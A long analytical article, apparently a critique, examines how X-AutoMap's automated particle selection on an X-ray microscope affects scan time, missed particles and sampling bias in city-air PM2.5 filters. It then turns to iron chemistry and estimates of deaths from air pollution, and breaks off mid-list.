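Much of the selected area was probably bare filter. A round particle 1 micrometre across covers about 0.8 square micrometres. If dilation with a 3-by-3 kernel widens its box to 2 micrometres on each side, the microscope scans 4 square micrometres, five times the particle's area. At that ratio, particles covering 4 or 5 percent of the filter would produce a selected fraction of 22 percent.

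### Time lost between measurements

None of these calculations includes overhead, the time when the microscope is running but not measuring. *Cryo scanning transmission X-ray microscope optimized for spectrotomography* (2018) describes a scan on a different X-ray microscope. The scan covered 200 by 200 points at 1 millisecond each and took 126 seconds, of which the microscope spent only 40 seconds (31.7 percent) measuring.

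That instrument scanned point by point and spent a tenth as long on each point as HXN does in a fine scan, so its overhead of about 2.15 milliseconds per point took up an unusually large share of the scan time. The same overhead per point at HXN would lengthen the uniform scan from 44 hours to 54.

HXN keeps the sample moving instead of stopping at every point, but the motors still have to turn around at the end of each row. According to *Progress and outlook on advanced fly scans based on Mamba* (2023), a paper on scanning software for a Chinese synchrotron, these turns become a bottleneck when each row takes very little time. Scanning only selected particles shortens the rows, so the turns take up a larger share of the scan time.

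If each turn takes half a second, it adds 10 percent to the 5 seconds needed to measure a row across a full tile, but 50 percent to the 1 second needed for a row across a target 5 micrometres wide. If the program also needed a minute per tile to move from the coarse scan to the fine ones, 10 hours would be enough for only about 200 targets of that size, and the selected fraction would be about 12 percent.

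The uniform scan would also take longer, about 49 hours, with the same half-second turns. If the team's 10 hours includes overhead, comparing it with 44 hours without overhead slightly understates the time saved.

### How the saving depends on the sample

Without overhead, X-AutoMap's time is the coarse scan plus the selected fraction of the uniform scan. Dividing the uniform scan's time by this total gives a simple formula:

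speed-up = 1 / (*f* + 0.005)

The table applies it to three samples of the same size. The last column adds a minute per tile for the handover between coarse and fine scans, which is the upper end of what the team reports. Over 64 tiles, that adds 0.024 to the denominator.

| Selected fraction | Time without overhead | Speed-up | Speed-up with one-minute handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (sparse) | 1.1 hours | 40 times | 20 times |
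| 0.22 (upper limit for the city air sample) | 10 hours | 4.4 times | 4.0 times |
| 0.60 (crowded) | 26.9 hours | 1.7 times | 1.6 times |

The fourfold gain therefore applies to one sample and one set of rules. On a sparse filter the gain could be much larger, although handovers would then take up about half the run. On a crowded filter the microscope would spend nearly all its time on fine scans, so faster handovers would hardly help. The run would still finish about 17 hours sooner than a uniform scan.

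Researchers have some control over how much empty space the scan can skip. Drawing air through a filter for less time when collecting the sample leaves fewer particles on it, and so more empty space. If a team collected for the same time on a clean day and a smoggy one, selection would probably save less scanning time on the smoggy day's filter.

The speed-up also depends on the rules for selecting particles. A stricter rule selects fewer, so scanning finishes sooner, even if the rule leaves out some that the researcher wanted.

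The time saved is meaningful only alongside the share of relevant features the program missed, which Deleon and colleagues estimate at about 20 percent. By that estimate, the program captured about 80 percent of the features while scanning at most 22 percent of the area. Randomly placed rectangles covering the same share of the filter would capture only about 22 percent of the features, so the program's selection did far better than chance.

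### A full scan or a person

Press accounts describe the 44 hours differently. EcoPortal reported in October that the system can automatically handle up to 500 particles, which would normally take about 44 hours of manual data collection at HXN. A second EcoPortal article, *Brookhaven desarrolla una tecnología de rayos X* (2026), compares 10 hours for about 500 particles with 44 hours by manual methods.

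The preprint gives no particle count, and its 44 hours is for a uniform scan, which measures every patch of bare filter. A person choosing targets skips most of the bare filter, as the program does, so the two baselines are very different.

Five hundred is a plausible number of particles. It would allow about 70 seconds of fine scanning for each, enough to cover a square 4.2 micrometres wide. A square that size would fit the largest PM2.5 particle with some space around it.

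The press accounts are probably wrong to describe the 44 hours as manual work, because the figure closely matches the calculated time for a uniform scan. The beam needs 70 seconds per particle whether a person or the software draws the rectangle. To reach 44 hours, a person would have to spend another 34 hours choosing targets and setting up scans, or about four minutes per particle. Someone who typed in every scan separately might take that long.

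The next table gives rough estimates for a person who chooses the same targets as the program. The five minutes per tile and 30 seconds per rectangle are assumptions, since Deleon and colleagues report no timed comparison with an operator.

| Method | Time on the microscope | Compared with X-AutoMap's 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform scan | 44.4 hours | 4.4 times as long |
| Person studies each tile for 5 minutes before its fine scans | 15.3 hours | 1.5 times as long |
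| Person surveys all the tiles, then spends 30 seconds marking each of 500 rectangles | 14.2 hours | 1.4 times as long |

On these assumptions, most of the fourfold gain comes from skipping empty parts of the filter, which people already do. The program itself would save four or five hours of microscope time and many hours of tedious work for the scientist.

Working hours could make the difference larger. The person who studies one tile at a time has to be present throughout. If they worked eight hours a day and the microscope sat idle for the 16 hours between shifts, the job would take up about 31 hours of beamtime. Gaps like this may help explain why Brookhaven National Laboratory says the manual process often takes several days. The person who marks all the rectangles first could queue them and go home.

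An expert could also finish before the program by choosing fewer particles. Fifty well-chosen particles would need only about an hour of fine scanning. They might show that a certain kind of particle exists, but they would give a poor estimate of how common it is.

Other laboratories also use full scans as their baseline. The Advanced Light Source tested gpCAM, a program that steers data collection, on a rock-like deposit made by marine microbes. The program needed 200 measurements to find and resolve the areas of interest, compared with about 10,000 for a full grid, and cut the time from more than eight hours to 30 minutes or less. The number of measurements fell by a factor of 50 but the time by a factor of only about 16, so each measurement may have taken up to three times as long. This comparison also doesn't measure how well an experienced user would have done.

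Comparisons between two instruments doing the same job are easier to interpret. For example, the Department of Energy's *One Day's Work in an Hour* describes a microscope that takes about an hour to produce a 3D image that once took a day.

### Collecting data and analysing it

The 44 and 10 hours cover only data collection. In the headline of its announcement, Brookhaven National Laboratory credits automation with accelerating X-ray "analysis", which in everyday use could mean the whole study of a sample. EcoPortal goes further, describing the tool as saving scientists hours of processing information.

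After the microscope finishes, researchers still have to fit the spectra to separate overlapping peaks, estimate how much of each element is present and decide what kind of particle it is. Deleon and colleagues do not report how long any of this took.

Selection should make the computing easier, since the fine scans produced at most about 3.5 million spectra and a uniform scan would have produced 16 million. Interpreting the particles may not become easier to the same degree. If a scientist spent five minutes on each of 500 particles, that would add about 42 hours to either method. The whole study would then take about 52 hours with X-AutoMap and 86 with a uniform scan, making X-AutoMap about 1.7 times as fast rather than 4.4 times.

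The announcement, reprinted by AZoNano, also credits the software with "improving precision". The fine scan uses the same step size and dwell time as the uniform scan in the comparison, so both should capture any one particle in about the same detail. The phrase may refer to choosing targets more consistently than a person would, but the preprint does not measure that.

### How to test the program against an expert

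A fair test would start with a uniform scan of a smaller area, such as a square of 100 by 100 micrometres, which would take about 11 hours. Someone who had not written the program's rules would then go through the fitted maps and list the particles that matched an agreed description, such as iron and calcium without silicon. The program's selections could be checked against that list. If the program's own rules determined the list, the test would only compare the rules with themselves.

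Several experienced operators would receive the coarse maps of that area and the same description. Each would mark the rectangles to scan without seeing the program's choices, and someone would time how long this took. X-AutoMap would work from the same maps.

The microscope would not have to scan anything again, because the uniform scan already contains the detailed data for every possible rectangle. Researchers could cut out the rectangles each operator chose and calculate the scanning time from their size. They could therefore test any number of operators and rules with one night of beamtime.

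Every participant would need the same time limit, which would include the time spent choosing what to scan. Otherwise an operator who marked three obvious particles would look faster than one who searched the whole area. The limit could be two and a half hours, a quarter of the 10 hours X-AutoMap took for an area four times as large. The main result would be how many of the listed particles each participant captured. The operators' choices would also show how much experts disagree, which would test the complaint that manual selection is subjective.

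A live trial would still be necessary, because the calculated times leave out motor delays, failed scans and idle nights. The team could have the program scan one area of a filter and an operator scan a neighbouring area, then swap the areas and repeat, in case one has more particles. They would need to record the operator's working time separately from the microscope's, because the program could spare the operator a night's work even if it saved no beamtime.

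## Which particles are missed, and how selection skews a sample

Deleon and colleagues estimate that X-AutoMap missed about 20 percent of the potential features in the city air sample, mainly because some signals were too weak for the program to find and some features fell outside the rules. A map in their paper marks examples of the missed features with yellow boxes and the regions that the microscope scanned in detail with white boxes.

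The team considered the loss acceptable because the run took less than a quarter of the time of a uniform scan. That is reasonable for a researcher who wants examples of common particles. If the program has a 20 percent chance of missing each particle, the chance of missing a type entirely is about one in ten million when it occurs ten times on the sample, but one in five when it occurs only once.

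Those odds assume that the program misses particles at random, but neither of the causes the team gives is random. The program can miss every particle of a given type if they are all faint or all contain silicon, which the rule excludes.

### What the estimate leaves open

Deleon and colleagues do not explain how they counted the features the program should have found, which they call "potential" in one passage and "expected" in another. They had no uniform scan to check against, so they probably counted what they could see in the coarse maps. If so, their estimate leaves out every particle too small or faint to appear there, and the true share of missed particles is higher.

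The estimate may also count some correct exclusions as misses. The rule Fe AND Ca NOT Si is meant to reject particles that contain silicon, so rejecting one is a miss only if the researcher wanted a wider range of particles than the rule describes.

The team does not report how many of the selected regions turned out to be uninteresting, either. Judging a selection method takes two figures:

- The miss rate is the share of relevant features that the program does not select.
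- The false selection rate is the share of selected regions that contain nothing relevant.

Suppose an area has 100 relevant particles and the program selects 120 regions. Eighty regions contain one relevant particle each, and 40 contain none. The miss rate is 20 out of 100, or 20 percent, and the false selection rate is 40 out of 120, or 33 percent. If the program had found the same 80 particles with 84 regions, the miss rate would still be 20 percent, but the false selection rate would be about 5 percent. In a 10-hour run with regions of equal size, this would cut the time spent scanning regions without relevant particles from more than three hours to about half an hour.

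### Particles too small or faint for the survey

The coarse scan measures points 500 nanometres apart, so a small particle can lie between them. The chance of hitting one depends on the beam's width, which Deleon and colleagues do not give. If the beam were round and 50 nanometres wide, it would touch a round particle 100 nanometres wide when their centres were less than 75 nanometres apart.

If the microscope stops at each point, the particle's centre must lie within 75 nanometres of one. A circle of that radius covers about 17,700 square nanometres, and there is one point for every 250,000 square nanometres of sample, so the chance of this is about 7 percent.

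If the sample moves continuously, the beam sweeps along each row and leaves gaps only between rows. The beam then hits the particle only if the particle's centre lies within a band 150 nanometres wide. There is one band every 500 nanometres, so the chance of a hit is 30 percent. The fine scans were continuous, and the coarse scan probably was too.

| Particle width | Chance of a hit, point by point | Chance of a hit, continuous rows |
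|---|---|---|
| 100 nm | 7% | 30% |
| 250 nm | 28% | 60% |
| 450 nm | 79% | 100% |
| 1,000 nm | 100% | 100% |

Continuous scanning hits the smallest particles about four times as often, but each hit gives only about a quarter of the signal on average. The beam crosses a 100-nanometre particle in about 1 millisecond and spends the rest of the 5 milliseconds on bare filter.

Even when the beam hits a particle, the signal may be too faint to notice. A particle 1 micrometre wide is ten times as thick as a 100-nanometre particle of the same material, and it fills its brightest pixel, while the smaller one fills only part of a pixel. The larger particle therefore yields about 60 times as many X-rays in that pixel. If it yielded 300, the smaller one would yield five, and a pixel of bare filter can yield that many by chance. EcoPortal also reports that the system can make errors with very small particles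 and brief chemical signals.

Rules that require two elements miss more particles, because the program has to detect both. If it found iron in 90 percent of the matching particles and calcium in 80 percent, and the misses were unrelated, it would find both elements in 72 percent.

### Particles that break a rule

The rule can reject a particle that is bright in every map. If a fragment of iron and calcium from an engine has stuck to a grain of soil, the silicon box around the grain overlaps the iron and calcium boxes, so NOT Si rejects the pair, even though the researcher would probably want to see it. Because the rule excludes fragments that have stuck to dust, a study of how pollution particles clump together would get distorted results.

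If the rule dropped NOT Si, the program would select the fragment, but it would also select any soil grain that shows both iron and calcium.

### Particles nobody asked for

The rules Deleon and colleagues describe for the city air sample used maps of iron, calcium and silicon, but the sample also contained copper and chromium. A speck of pure copper would leave no blob in any of the three maps, however bright it was.

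A researcher who thought to look for copper could map it afterwards from the coarse scan's spectra and, if beamtime remained, go back to scan the specks. Lead would be harder to find because exciting its strongest X-rays takes about 13 keV, more than the beam's 12 keV, and its weaker low-energy X-rays have nearly the same energy as sulphur's.

Microscopists using other instruments describe the same weakness. Barakati, Slautin and colleagues (2026), in *PATHFINDER*, point out that programs that find objects by a fixed policy rely on the operator to identify the interesting features beforehand, and leave much of the sample's variety unexplored. Pratiush, Barakati and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty-Driven Target-Space Discovery in Automated Electron and Scanning Probe Microscopy*, add that in complex materials the important objects may not be recognisable until they are measured in detail. On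 a pollution filter, a particle might look like ordinary iron in the coarse map but turn out to have a thin coating of something else.

The 20 percent estimate probably includes few particles of this kind, because people seldom count what they do not expect.

### Does automation remove bias?

Deleon and colleagues write that automation reduces bias. The argument, with its limits, runs as follows.

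1. Choices made by hand depend on the operator, which can introduce bias, as Brookhaven National Laboratory warns.
2. A program with fixed rules and settings makes the same choices from the same maps, whoever runs it.
3. The choices therefore stop varying with the operator.
4. Choices that never vary can still favour some particles over others.
5. The proportions among the selected particles can therefore differ from those on the filter.

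The first three steps support the team's claim if bias means differences between operators. But they don't make the selection representative, because a repeatable method can still skew the sample the same way every time.

The distortion can be large. In this invented example, a sample has 1,000 particles and the selection rule is Fe AND Ca NOT Si. Some soil and other particles are selected because the coarse scan misread them.

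| Kind of particle | Number on the sample | Chance of selection | Number selected | Share of sample | Share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and calcium, no silicon | 100 | 80% | 80 | 10% | 64% |
| Soil | 600 | 5% | 30 | 60% | 24% |
| Other | 300 | 5% | 15 | 30% | 12% |

Someone who counted only the fine scans would conclude that nearly two-thirds of the particles were of the first kind, when the true share is a tenth.

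Using the sample to estimate what is in the air adds another source of error. The surveyed square covers 0.04 square millimetres, while a standard American filter for monitoring PM2.5 collects particles over about 12 square centimetres, roughly 30,000 times that area. A person still decides which part of the sample to survey.

EcoPortal reports that the system is not yet ready to detect reductions in air pollution or major changes in its composition. Skewed selection could be part of the reason. If the program found 80 percent of one kind of particle on every filter, a drop in the count from 80 to 40 would still show that the number of those particles had halved. But researchers adjust the thresholds for each sample, and more particles merge on crowded filters, so a change in the count could come from the settings or the crowding instead of the air.

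#### Correcting the skew

Researchers can check how the program skews the sample, because its rules are explicit and the coarse scan covers the whole area, including the parts the program then skips. They can count the blobs of each kind in the coarse maps and compare the totals with what the program selected.

If researchers know the chance of selection for each kind of particle, they can correct the counts by dividing each count by that chance. In the example, 80 ÷ 0.8 gives 100 particles of iron and calcium, 30 ÷ 0.05 gives 600 of soil, and 15 ÷ 0.05 gives 300 others, which are the true numbers.

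Those chances can't be known without checking some of the particles that the program rejected. Small chances also make the corrected numbers unreliable, because each selected soil grain counts as 20. No correction can recover a kind of particle that the program never selects.

### Random checks

The simplest remedy is to scan some randomly chosen regions as well. Scanning a hundred squares, each 5 micrometres wide, would take about 2.8 hours of measuring time and cover 6.25 percent of the 200-by-200-micrometre area.

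If the program scanned 500 relevant particles, and these were 80 percent of the total, it missed about 125. The random squares would contain about eight of those, give or take three. From that count, the team could estimate that the program missed between 80 and 170 particles, or 14 to 25 percent of the total. If the true miss rate were 40 percent, the squares would contain about 21 missed particles, so the check could expose a serious underestimate of the miss rate.

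Scanning random squares can also turn up particles that nobody thought to look for, but it is a poor way to find rare ones. If none of the 100 squares contained a certain kind of particle, researchers could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 3 percent of such squares contained it. The area holds 1,600 squares of that size, so nearly 50 could still contain that kind.

A quicker check would be to scan a random tenth of the blobs that the rules rejected and count each as ten. Every particle visible in the coarse maps would then have a known chance of selection, which the correction needs. Particles that left no blob would still be missing, so a thorough check would also include scans of some random squares.

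### Looser thresholds or a better survey

If the missed features are about as large as the ones the program found, fine scans of all of them would add at most about two and a half hours. Telling them apart from noise would be harder. With a background of one count per pixel, lowering the threshold from five counts to four would raise the number of false spots in a tile from about 9 to about 47. Each false spot would take 9 seconds to scan after dilation, so without filtering, the extra ones would add about six hours over 64 tiles.

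Requiring two elements would remove some of the false boxes, but fewer than one might expect. If both maps had that background, about 22 pairs of false boxes would overlap by chance in each tile at a threshold of four, and about one pair at a threshold of five.

Improving the coarse scan looks like a better use of time, because it takes only 13 minutes of the 10 hours. Measuring each point for 20 milliseconds instead of 5 would add 40 minutes and halve the relative noise. Halving the step to 250 nanometres instead would add the same time and raise the chance of hitting a 100-nanometre particle in a continuous scan from 30 to 60 percent. Steps of 150 nanometres would hit every particle of that size, but the survey would take about two and a half hours. Any extra particles it found would also need fine scans.

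### Scanning by probability

The Bayesian models that Deleon and colleagues hope to add could also help catch rare particles. The current rules simply accept or reject each spot. A probabilistic version could rank a spot with a 20 percent chance of being something rare above one that is almost certainly the two-hundredth example of a common type.

The team does not estimate how much extra beamtime the method would need. If the run had a fixed length, it would need little, because the method would mostly change the order of the scans. But the microscope would then have time for fewer of the common particles.

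It would also add a skew, since the microscope would spend more time wherever the model predicted rare particles. Researchers could correct for this if the program selected spots at random, using probabilities it had calculated, and saved those probabilities. The correction wouldn't work if the program always took the highest-ranked spot, because the others would have had no chance of selection.

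### Searching for novelty

Other groups have built programs that look for measurements unlike those already collected. In *Beyond Optimization*, Bulanadi, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026; first online October 2025) tested the idea on a thin film of lead titanate. Voltage can flip the material's electric polarisation, and a scanning probe microscope, which uses a fine tip instead of a beam, can record how each spot responds.

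The team already had recordings from 10,000 spots, so they could compare each program's choices with the complete data. Each program started from 10 spots and then chose about 200. One searched for a preset target, the largest response by a standard measure. The others prioritized spots where they predicted unusual responses.

| How the program chose spots | Variety of the recorded responses | Final error in predicting the whole film |
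|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | about 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Novelty | 0.15 to 0.17 | about 0.16 |
| Random | 0.140 | not reported |

The fixed-target program at first cut its prediction error from 0.24 to 0.18, but the error rose again as it kept measuring similar places. The data it collected were no more varied than random choice would have produced. The novelty programs made better predictions and collected more varied data, although the gain in variety was modest. In live trials on a microscope, they again collected more varied data than the fixed-target program.

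The variety in all 10,000 recordings was 0.141, which 200 random spots reproduced almost exactly. The novelty programs exceeded it because they chose too many unusual spots. This oversampling is useful for discovery, but it would make counts from a pollution filter less representative.

Noise can also look like novelty. Bulanadi and colleagues rejected two of their five scoring methods because those two gave too much priority to areas with weak signals. A coarse scan at 5 milliseconds a point would be especially prone to this error.

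Pratiush and colleagues developed a similar search for an electron microscope. It starts with random points, learns to predict the detailed measurement from a quick image, and scores each new spot by how far its predicted value is from the nearest values in a reference set of earlier measurements. If that set contained 10, 11, 12 and 30, and the program used the two nearest values, a spot predicted at 20 would score 8.5, the average of its distances from 12 and 11. A spot predicted at 11.5 would score 0.5, so the microscope would measure the first spot. People still influence the search by choosing which number summarises each measurement and which earlier results go in the reference set.

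Barakati and colleagues object that pure novelty detection follows the data and ignores the physical question behind the experiment. Their program balances novelty against a chosen target. In tests on stored electron microscope data and on a working scanning probe microscope, they found that it explored a wider range of behaviour without settling on one apparent best answer.

X-AutoMap could adopt a simple version of that compromise. In one hour of beamtime, it could finely scan 36 squares, each 5 micrometres wide, around the most unusual spectra in the coarse survey, and the rules could choose the remaining areas to scan. Repeating the coarse measurement at those unusual spots first would take seconds and eliminate many that were only noise.

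## What the scans showed about the particles, and what that says about health

In the fine scans of the city air sample, iron, calcium and silicon appeared side by side, fully mixed or partly overlapping. Deleon and colleagues also detected copper and chromium, spread unevenly among particles that were mostly less than a micrometre across. The maps show how elements are arranged within single particles, which nobody can learn once the filter is dissolved. They do not identify compounds, and the team did not test whether any of the particles were toxic.

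### Three patterns of iron, calcium and silicon

In some particles, areas rich in calcium and silicon lie next to spots of iron, with little mixing. Deleon and colleagues interpret these as separate particles that have stuck together. For example, a flake of iron from a brake might have hit a soil grain in the air. But the map would look the same if the two had landed next to each other on the filter.

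In others, all three elements fill the same area, which the team takes as a sign of chemically or physically mixed material. This pattern doesn't show whether a particle came from pollution or soil. Coal furnace ash is often a glass, formed by melting, that contains all three elements, but the common minerals augite and hornblende also contain iron, calcium and silicon.

In the remaining pattern, two elements partly overlap and the other is separate. The team suggests this results from partial mixing at the surface or a more complex formation process. Iron that dissolved in acidic moisture and then solidified as a coating on one side of a mineral grain would produce this pattern.

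Some of the apparent mixing may not be real, because X-rays pass through the whole particle and the map flattens it. An iron fragment lying on top of a calcium grain therefore looks like a blend of the two. Mapping the same particle from a second angle would help distinguish an overlap from a true blend. Grains smaller than the 50-nanometre steps also blur together. *Iron speciation in particulate matter (PM2.5) from urban Los Angeles using spectro-microscopy* (Pattammattel, Leppert and colleagues, 2020) describes one common type of iron particle as a cluster 50 to 500 nanometres wide, made of grains as small as 5 nanometres. A fine scan could show such a cluster as fully mixed.

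The preprint gives examples of each pattern but no counts, so readers cannot tell whether fully mixed particles were common or rare. A count from the fine scans alone would depend on the rules for choosing what to scan as well as on which particles were in the air.

### What an elemental map leaves out

An iron map shows where the iron is, but not its chemical state, meaning how many electrons its atoms have lost and what they are bonded to. Metallic iron, rust and iron-bearing clay all emit X-rays at 6.40 keV, to within this detector's precision. Chemical state can matter a great deal in the body. In dust from mine waste, it controls how much arsenic and lead can dissolve in body fluids, according to *Molecular speciation controls arsenic and lead bioaccessibility in fugitive dusts*.

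Finding the chemical state requires X-ray absorption spectroscopy. The most relevant type here is XANES (X-ray absorption near-edge structure).

1. The operator sets the beam just below 7,112 electronvolts (7.112 keV), the energy at which iron metal starts to absorb strongly.
2. The beam's energy rises in small steps, and the detector records the fluorescence at each one. The signal jumps when the beam can eject iron's innermost electrons.
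3. Researchers compare the position and shape of the jump with those of known compounds.

An iron atom that has lost electrons holds its remaining electrons more tightly, so its jump comes at an energy a few electronvolts higher. *Characterization and Toxic Potency of Airborne Particles*, a study of dust from electronics recycling, used the energy halfway up the jump to estimate how many electrons the iron had lost on average. The comparison with known compounds also works for other metals. *Heavy metals concentrations and speciation of Pb and Ni* describes its use for lead and nickel in Cairo's air.

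If a spot contains several compounds, researchers look for the blend of known spectra that best matches the measured one. For one iron-rich spot about 20 micrometres wide in the Los Angeles sample, the best match was 61 percent ferrihydrite (a rust-like iron hydroxide), 30 percent metallic iron and 6 percent magnetite (a magnetic iron oxide).

Pattammattel and colleagues report using HXN to make chemical maps with details under 20 nanometres from as few as about 20,000 atoms. They used beams of 12 to 18 keV, which suit arsenic but are far above the energy needed for iron. Mapping iron would probably require their earlier lenses, which resolved details just under 50 nanometres.

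The main obstacle is time, because every beam energy needs its own map. Scanning 500 particles at 50 energies would take about 20 days if each scan took 70 seconds. A team would have to choose a few dozen particles, or use software to pick the most useful energies and measure only those.

#### Carbon, nitrogen and lead

Much of the mass on a filter never appears in the maps because X-AutoMap's detector can't pick up the lightest elements. One of these, carbon, made up more than 30 percent of the Los Angeles particles. The detector also misses ammonium nitrate, which consists of nitrogen, hydrogen and oxygen. O'Day, Pattammattel and colleagues found in *Iron Speciation in Respirable Particulate Matter and Implications for Human Health* (2022) that ammonium nitrate dominated the winter mass in California's San Joaquin Valley and made winter samples four to nine times heavier than summer ones.

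Lead is missing because the 12 keV beam could not excite its strongest X-rays. HXN can run at higher beam energies, so a researcher interested in lead could raise the energy.

The 12 keV beam is also poorly suited to tracing brake dust. Zirconium and barium helped the Los Angeles team identify fragments of brake pads. But at 12 keV, zirconium emits only low-energy X-rays that are hard to tell from those of phosphorus, and barium's main peak nearly coincides with titanium's.

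### Iron in Los Angeles air

The Los Angeles study shows how much more researchers can learn about iron by measuring its chemical state. Two of its authors, Pattammattel and O'Day, later worked on X-AutoMap. The study appeared online in October 2020 and in a 2021 journal issue.

The team sampled PM2.5 in November and early December 2016 at two sites, one beside Los Angeles International Airport and the other at the University of Southern California, just downwind of a freeway. Each of the four main samples took about a week to collect and weighed less than half a milligram.

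Iron was the most abundant transition metal at both sites and made up about 4 percent of the particles' mass. The air held 101 nanograms of iron per cubic metre near the airport and 202 near the freeway. The researchers used X-ray absorption on whole filters to measure the average mix of iron compounds, then examined small areas and single particles with X-ray and electron microscopes.

| Form of iron | Share of the iron | Main source the team proposes |
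|---|---|---|
| Ferrihydrite | 34–52% | Weathering of other iron particles |
| Hematite, an iron oxide | 13–23% | High-temperature combustion, mostly in vehicles |
| Magnetite | 10–24% | Brake wear |
| Iron in layered silicate minerals | 16–23% | Filler in brake pads, perhaps with some soil |
| Metallic iron | 2–6% | Brake or engine wear |

Pattammattel and colleagues concluded that most of the iron came from human activity. Their evidence is strongest for brakes as a source. Copper often appeared with the iron, as it does in brake pads, and chromium, a sign of steel engine parts, appeared in only 2 of 12 spots with metallic iron.

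The source of the silicates is less certain. Brake pads contain mica-like minerals that heat and grinding can alter, and the altered minerals resemble some soil minerals so closely that the team could not rule out a mixture of the two.

X-AutoMap's rule for city air selects particles that contain iron and calcium but no silicon. In Los Angeles, up to about a fifth of the iron was in silicates, minerals that contain silicon, and these may come mostly from brakes. If they do, the rule has a serious gap, because it would reject particles made of them. The Los Angeles team also found probable brake fragments in which iron, titanium, carbon and silicon occurred together.

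The whole-filter results are averages over a very large number of particles, but the team used electron microscopy to measure the iron's state in only 12, chosen for their strong iron signal. A program that finds particles automatically could let such a study measure many more of them individually.

### Where the 7 million deaths come from

Brookhaven National Laboratory doesn't name a source for its figure of 7 million premature deaths a year, but the number matches a long-standing World Health Organization (WHO) estimate of approximately 7 million deaths a year from outdoor and indoor air pollution combined. *9 out of 10 people worldwide breathe polluted air*, a 2018 announcement from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, gives the same figure for outdoor and household pollution.

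Household pollution comes largely from cooking with wood, charcoal and similar fuels. The smoke also contains fine particles, so Brookhaven's wording is defensible, but outdoor air accounts for only part of the total deaths. PAHO's *Ambient and Household Air Pollution and Health* attributes 4.2 million deaths to outdoor air pollution in 2016, and WHO's *Ambient (outdoor) air pollution* (2024) gives the same number for 2019.

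The most recent full global estimate is higher. The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air* (2025) attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution, about one in eight worldwide.

| Estimate | Outdoor and household | Outdoor only |
|---|---|---|
| PAHO, for 2016 | about 7 million | 4.2 million |
| WHO, 2024 fact sheet | 6.7 million | 4.2 million (2019) |
| Health Effects Institute, for 2023 | 7.9 million, including ozone | 4.9 million from PM2.5 |

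The institute also counts 2.8 million deaths from household pollution and 470,000 from ozone, a gas. Together with the 4.9 million, these add up to slightly more than the 7.9 million total, probably because some deaths fall into more than one group. The 4.9 million figure is the most relevant to a study of particles from city air.

A November 2026 study's model predicts 9.43 million fewer deaths in one year if 136 low- and middle-income countries met WHO's PM2.5 guideline, according to EconoTimes' *Study Estimates 9.43 Million Fewer Annual Deaths Under WHO PM2.5 Target* (2026). That is more than the institute's total for all air pollution worldwide, so the two calculations must rest on very different assumptions. The new figure is a projection for cleaner air, not an updated count of deaths.

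### Chemistry or total mass?

Brookhaven's announcement states as fact that a particle's toxicity depends on its chemical makeup. But estimates of deaths from air pollution usually start from the total mass of PM2.5 in the air, regardless of its composition. For example, the European Environment Agency's *Updated data shows over 220,000 premature deaths* attributes 222,000 deaths in the European Union in 2024 to PM2.5 concentrations above WHO's guideline level.

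The mass of particles in the air predicts harm to health well enough to be useful. In a study published in 1993, Harvard researchers followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found that the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted.

Health bodies still regulate particle pollution by mass. WHO's guideline is an annual average of 5 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre, with no separate limits for the iron, copper or soot in the particles. In a 2019 review, the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that no single component or source was consistently more closely linked to health effects than PM2.5 mass.

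Some particles may still be more harmful than others. If most cities have a broadly similar mixture, total mass will rise and fall with the amount of harmful particles, even if the rest do little harm. Total mass would be a worse guide to harm where the mixture changes.

O'Day and colleagues found such a change in the San Joaquin Valley when they compared samples from Fresno and Visalia, about 70 kilometres apart, over two consecutive weeks in January 2015. The total mass stayed about the same, but the iron changed.

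| Share of the iron | Fresno, first week | Fresno, second week | Visalia, first week | Visalia, second week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metallic | 32% | 4% | 15% | not detected |
| Bound to organic carbon | not detected | about 70% | not detected | 36% |

A health study based on mass would treat the two weeks as equal. The researchers had no data on illness in those weeks, so nobody knows whether the change affected anyone.

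#### How iron might do damage

The leading explanation for harm from metals is oxidative stress, in which reactive molecules form faster than the body can neutralise them. Iron can drive this because it readily gives up and takes back electrons. In the Fenton reaction, iron that has lost two electrons meets hydrogen peroxide, which cells produce naturally:

Fe²⁺ + H₂O₂ → Fe³⁺ + OH⁻ + •OH

The last product, the hydroxyl radical, reacts with almost any molecule near it. More hydrogen peroxide can then turn the Fe³⁺ back into Fe²⁺, so the same iron atom can react again.

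O'Day and colleagues propose that a core of metallic iron could keep this cycle going longer because it supplies fresh electrons to the particle's surface, though a growing crust of oxide would eventually stop it. They suggest that repeated bursts of the cycle could contribute to chronic disease as people inhale new particles over months or years. They did not test the idea on cells.

A person who breathed 15 cubic metres of the freeway air in a day would inhale about 3 micrograms of iron, thousands of times less than a normal day's diet contains, so any harm would have to come from the iron's form and where in the body it settles.

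Some inhaled iron apparently travels beyond the lungs. In *PM2.5 Induce Endothelial‐Mesenchymal Transition and Cardiac Fibrosis via the NCOA4‐Mediated Ferritinophagy*, mice inhaled PM2.5 for 90 days. Afterward, particles containing iron were the most numerous metal-bearing particles in their blood serum. These particles had also increased the most compared with mice that had not breathed the pollution. Because the mice inhaled a mixture, the particle counts alone cannot show how much harm the iron did.

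The evidence linking the particles' composition to illness is much weaker than the evidence about the composition itself. Pattammattel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established a clear relationship between total iron and health effects. O'Day and colleagues describe cell and animal studies of bulk composition as inconclusive or conflicting. Existing data fit two explanations. Only certain forms of iron may do harm, which a measurement of total iron can't distinguish, or iron may matter less than other ingredients.

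*ExposomeMap-PM* (2026), a map of how fine particles may cause disease, includes oxidative stress along with damage to the lung's lining, faulty energy production in cells and inflammation. Its makers checked it against gene activity after a three-day exposure to one reference particle. The genes that responded were 1.5 times as likely to be on the map as chance would predict. This supports the general account, but a test with one kind of particle cannot show which kinds are worse. The makers describe the mechanisms as only partly understood.

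Brookhaven's statement is therefore reasonable as toxicology, since a fragment of metal and a grain of salt surely act differently in a lung. But it is too strong as a guide to public health, because researchers cannot yet rank the particles in city air by the harm they do to people.

### From a particle map to a health finding

X-AutoMap could help with that ranking, but its maps would be an early part of a long investigation. A team might suspect, for example, that metallic iron particles from brakes are especially harmful.

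1. **Identify the material.** XANES would confirm that the particles contain metallic iron and not just rust.
2. **Trace the source.** The team would compare the particles with dust from brakes tested in a laboratory.
3. **Measure exposure.** They would correct their counts for selection and missed particles, then estimate how many such particles people inhale, using filters from many places and days.
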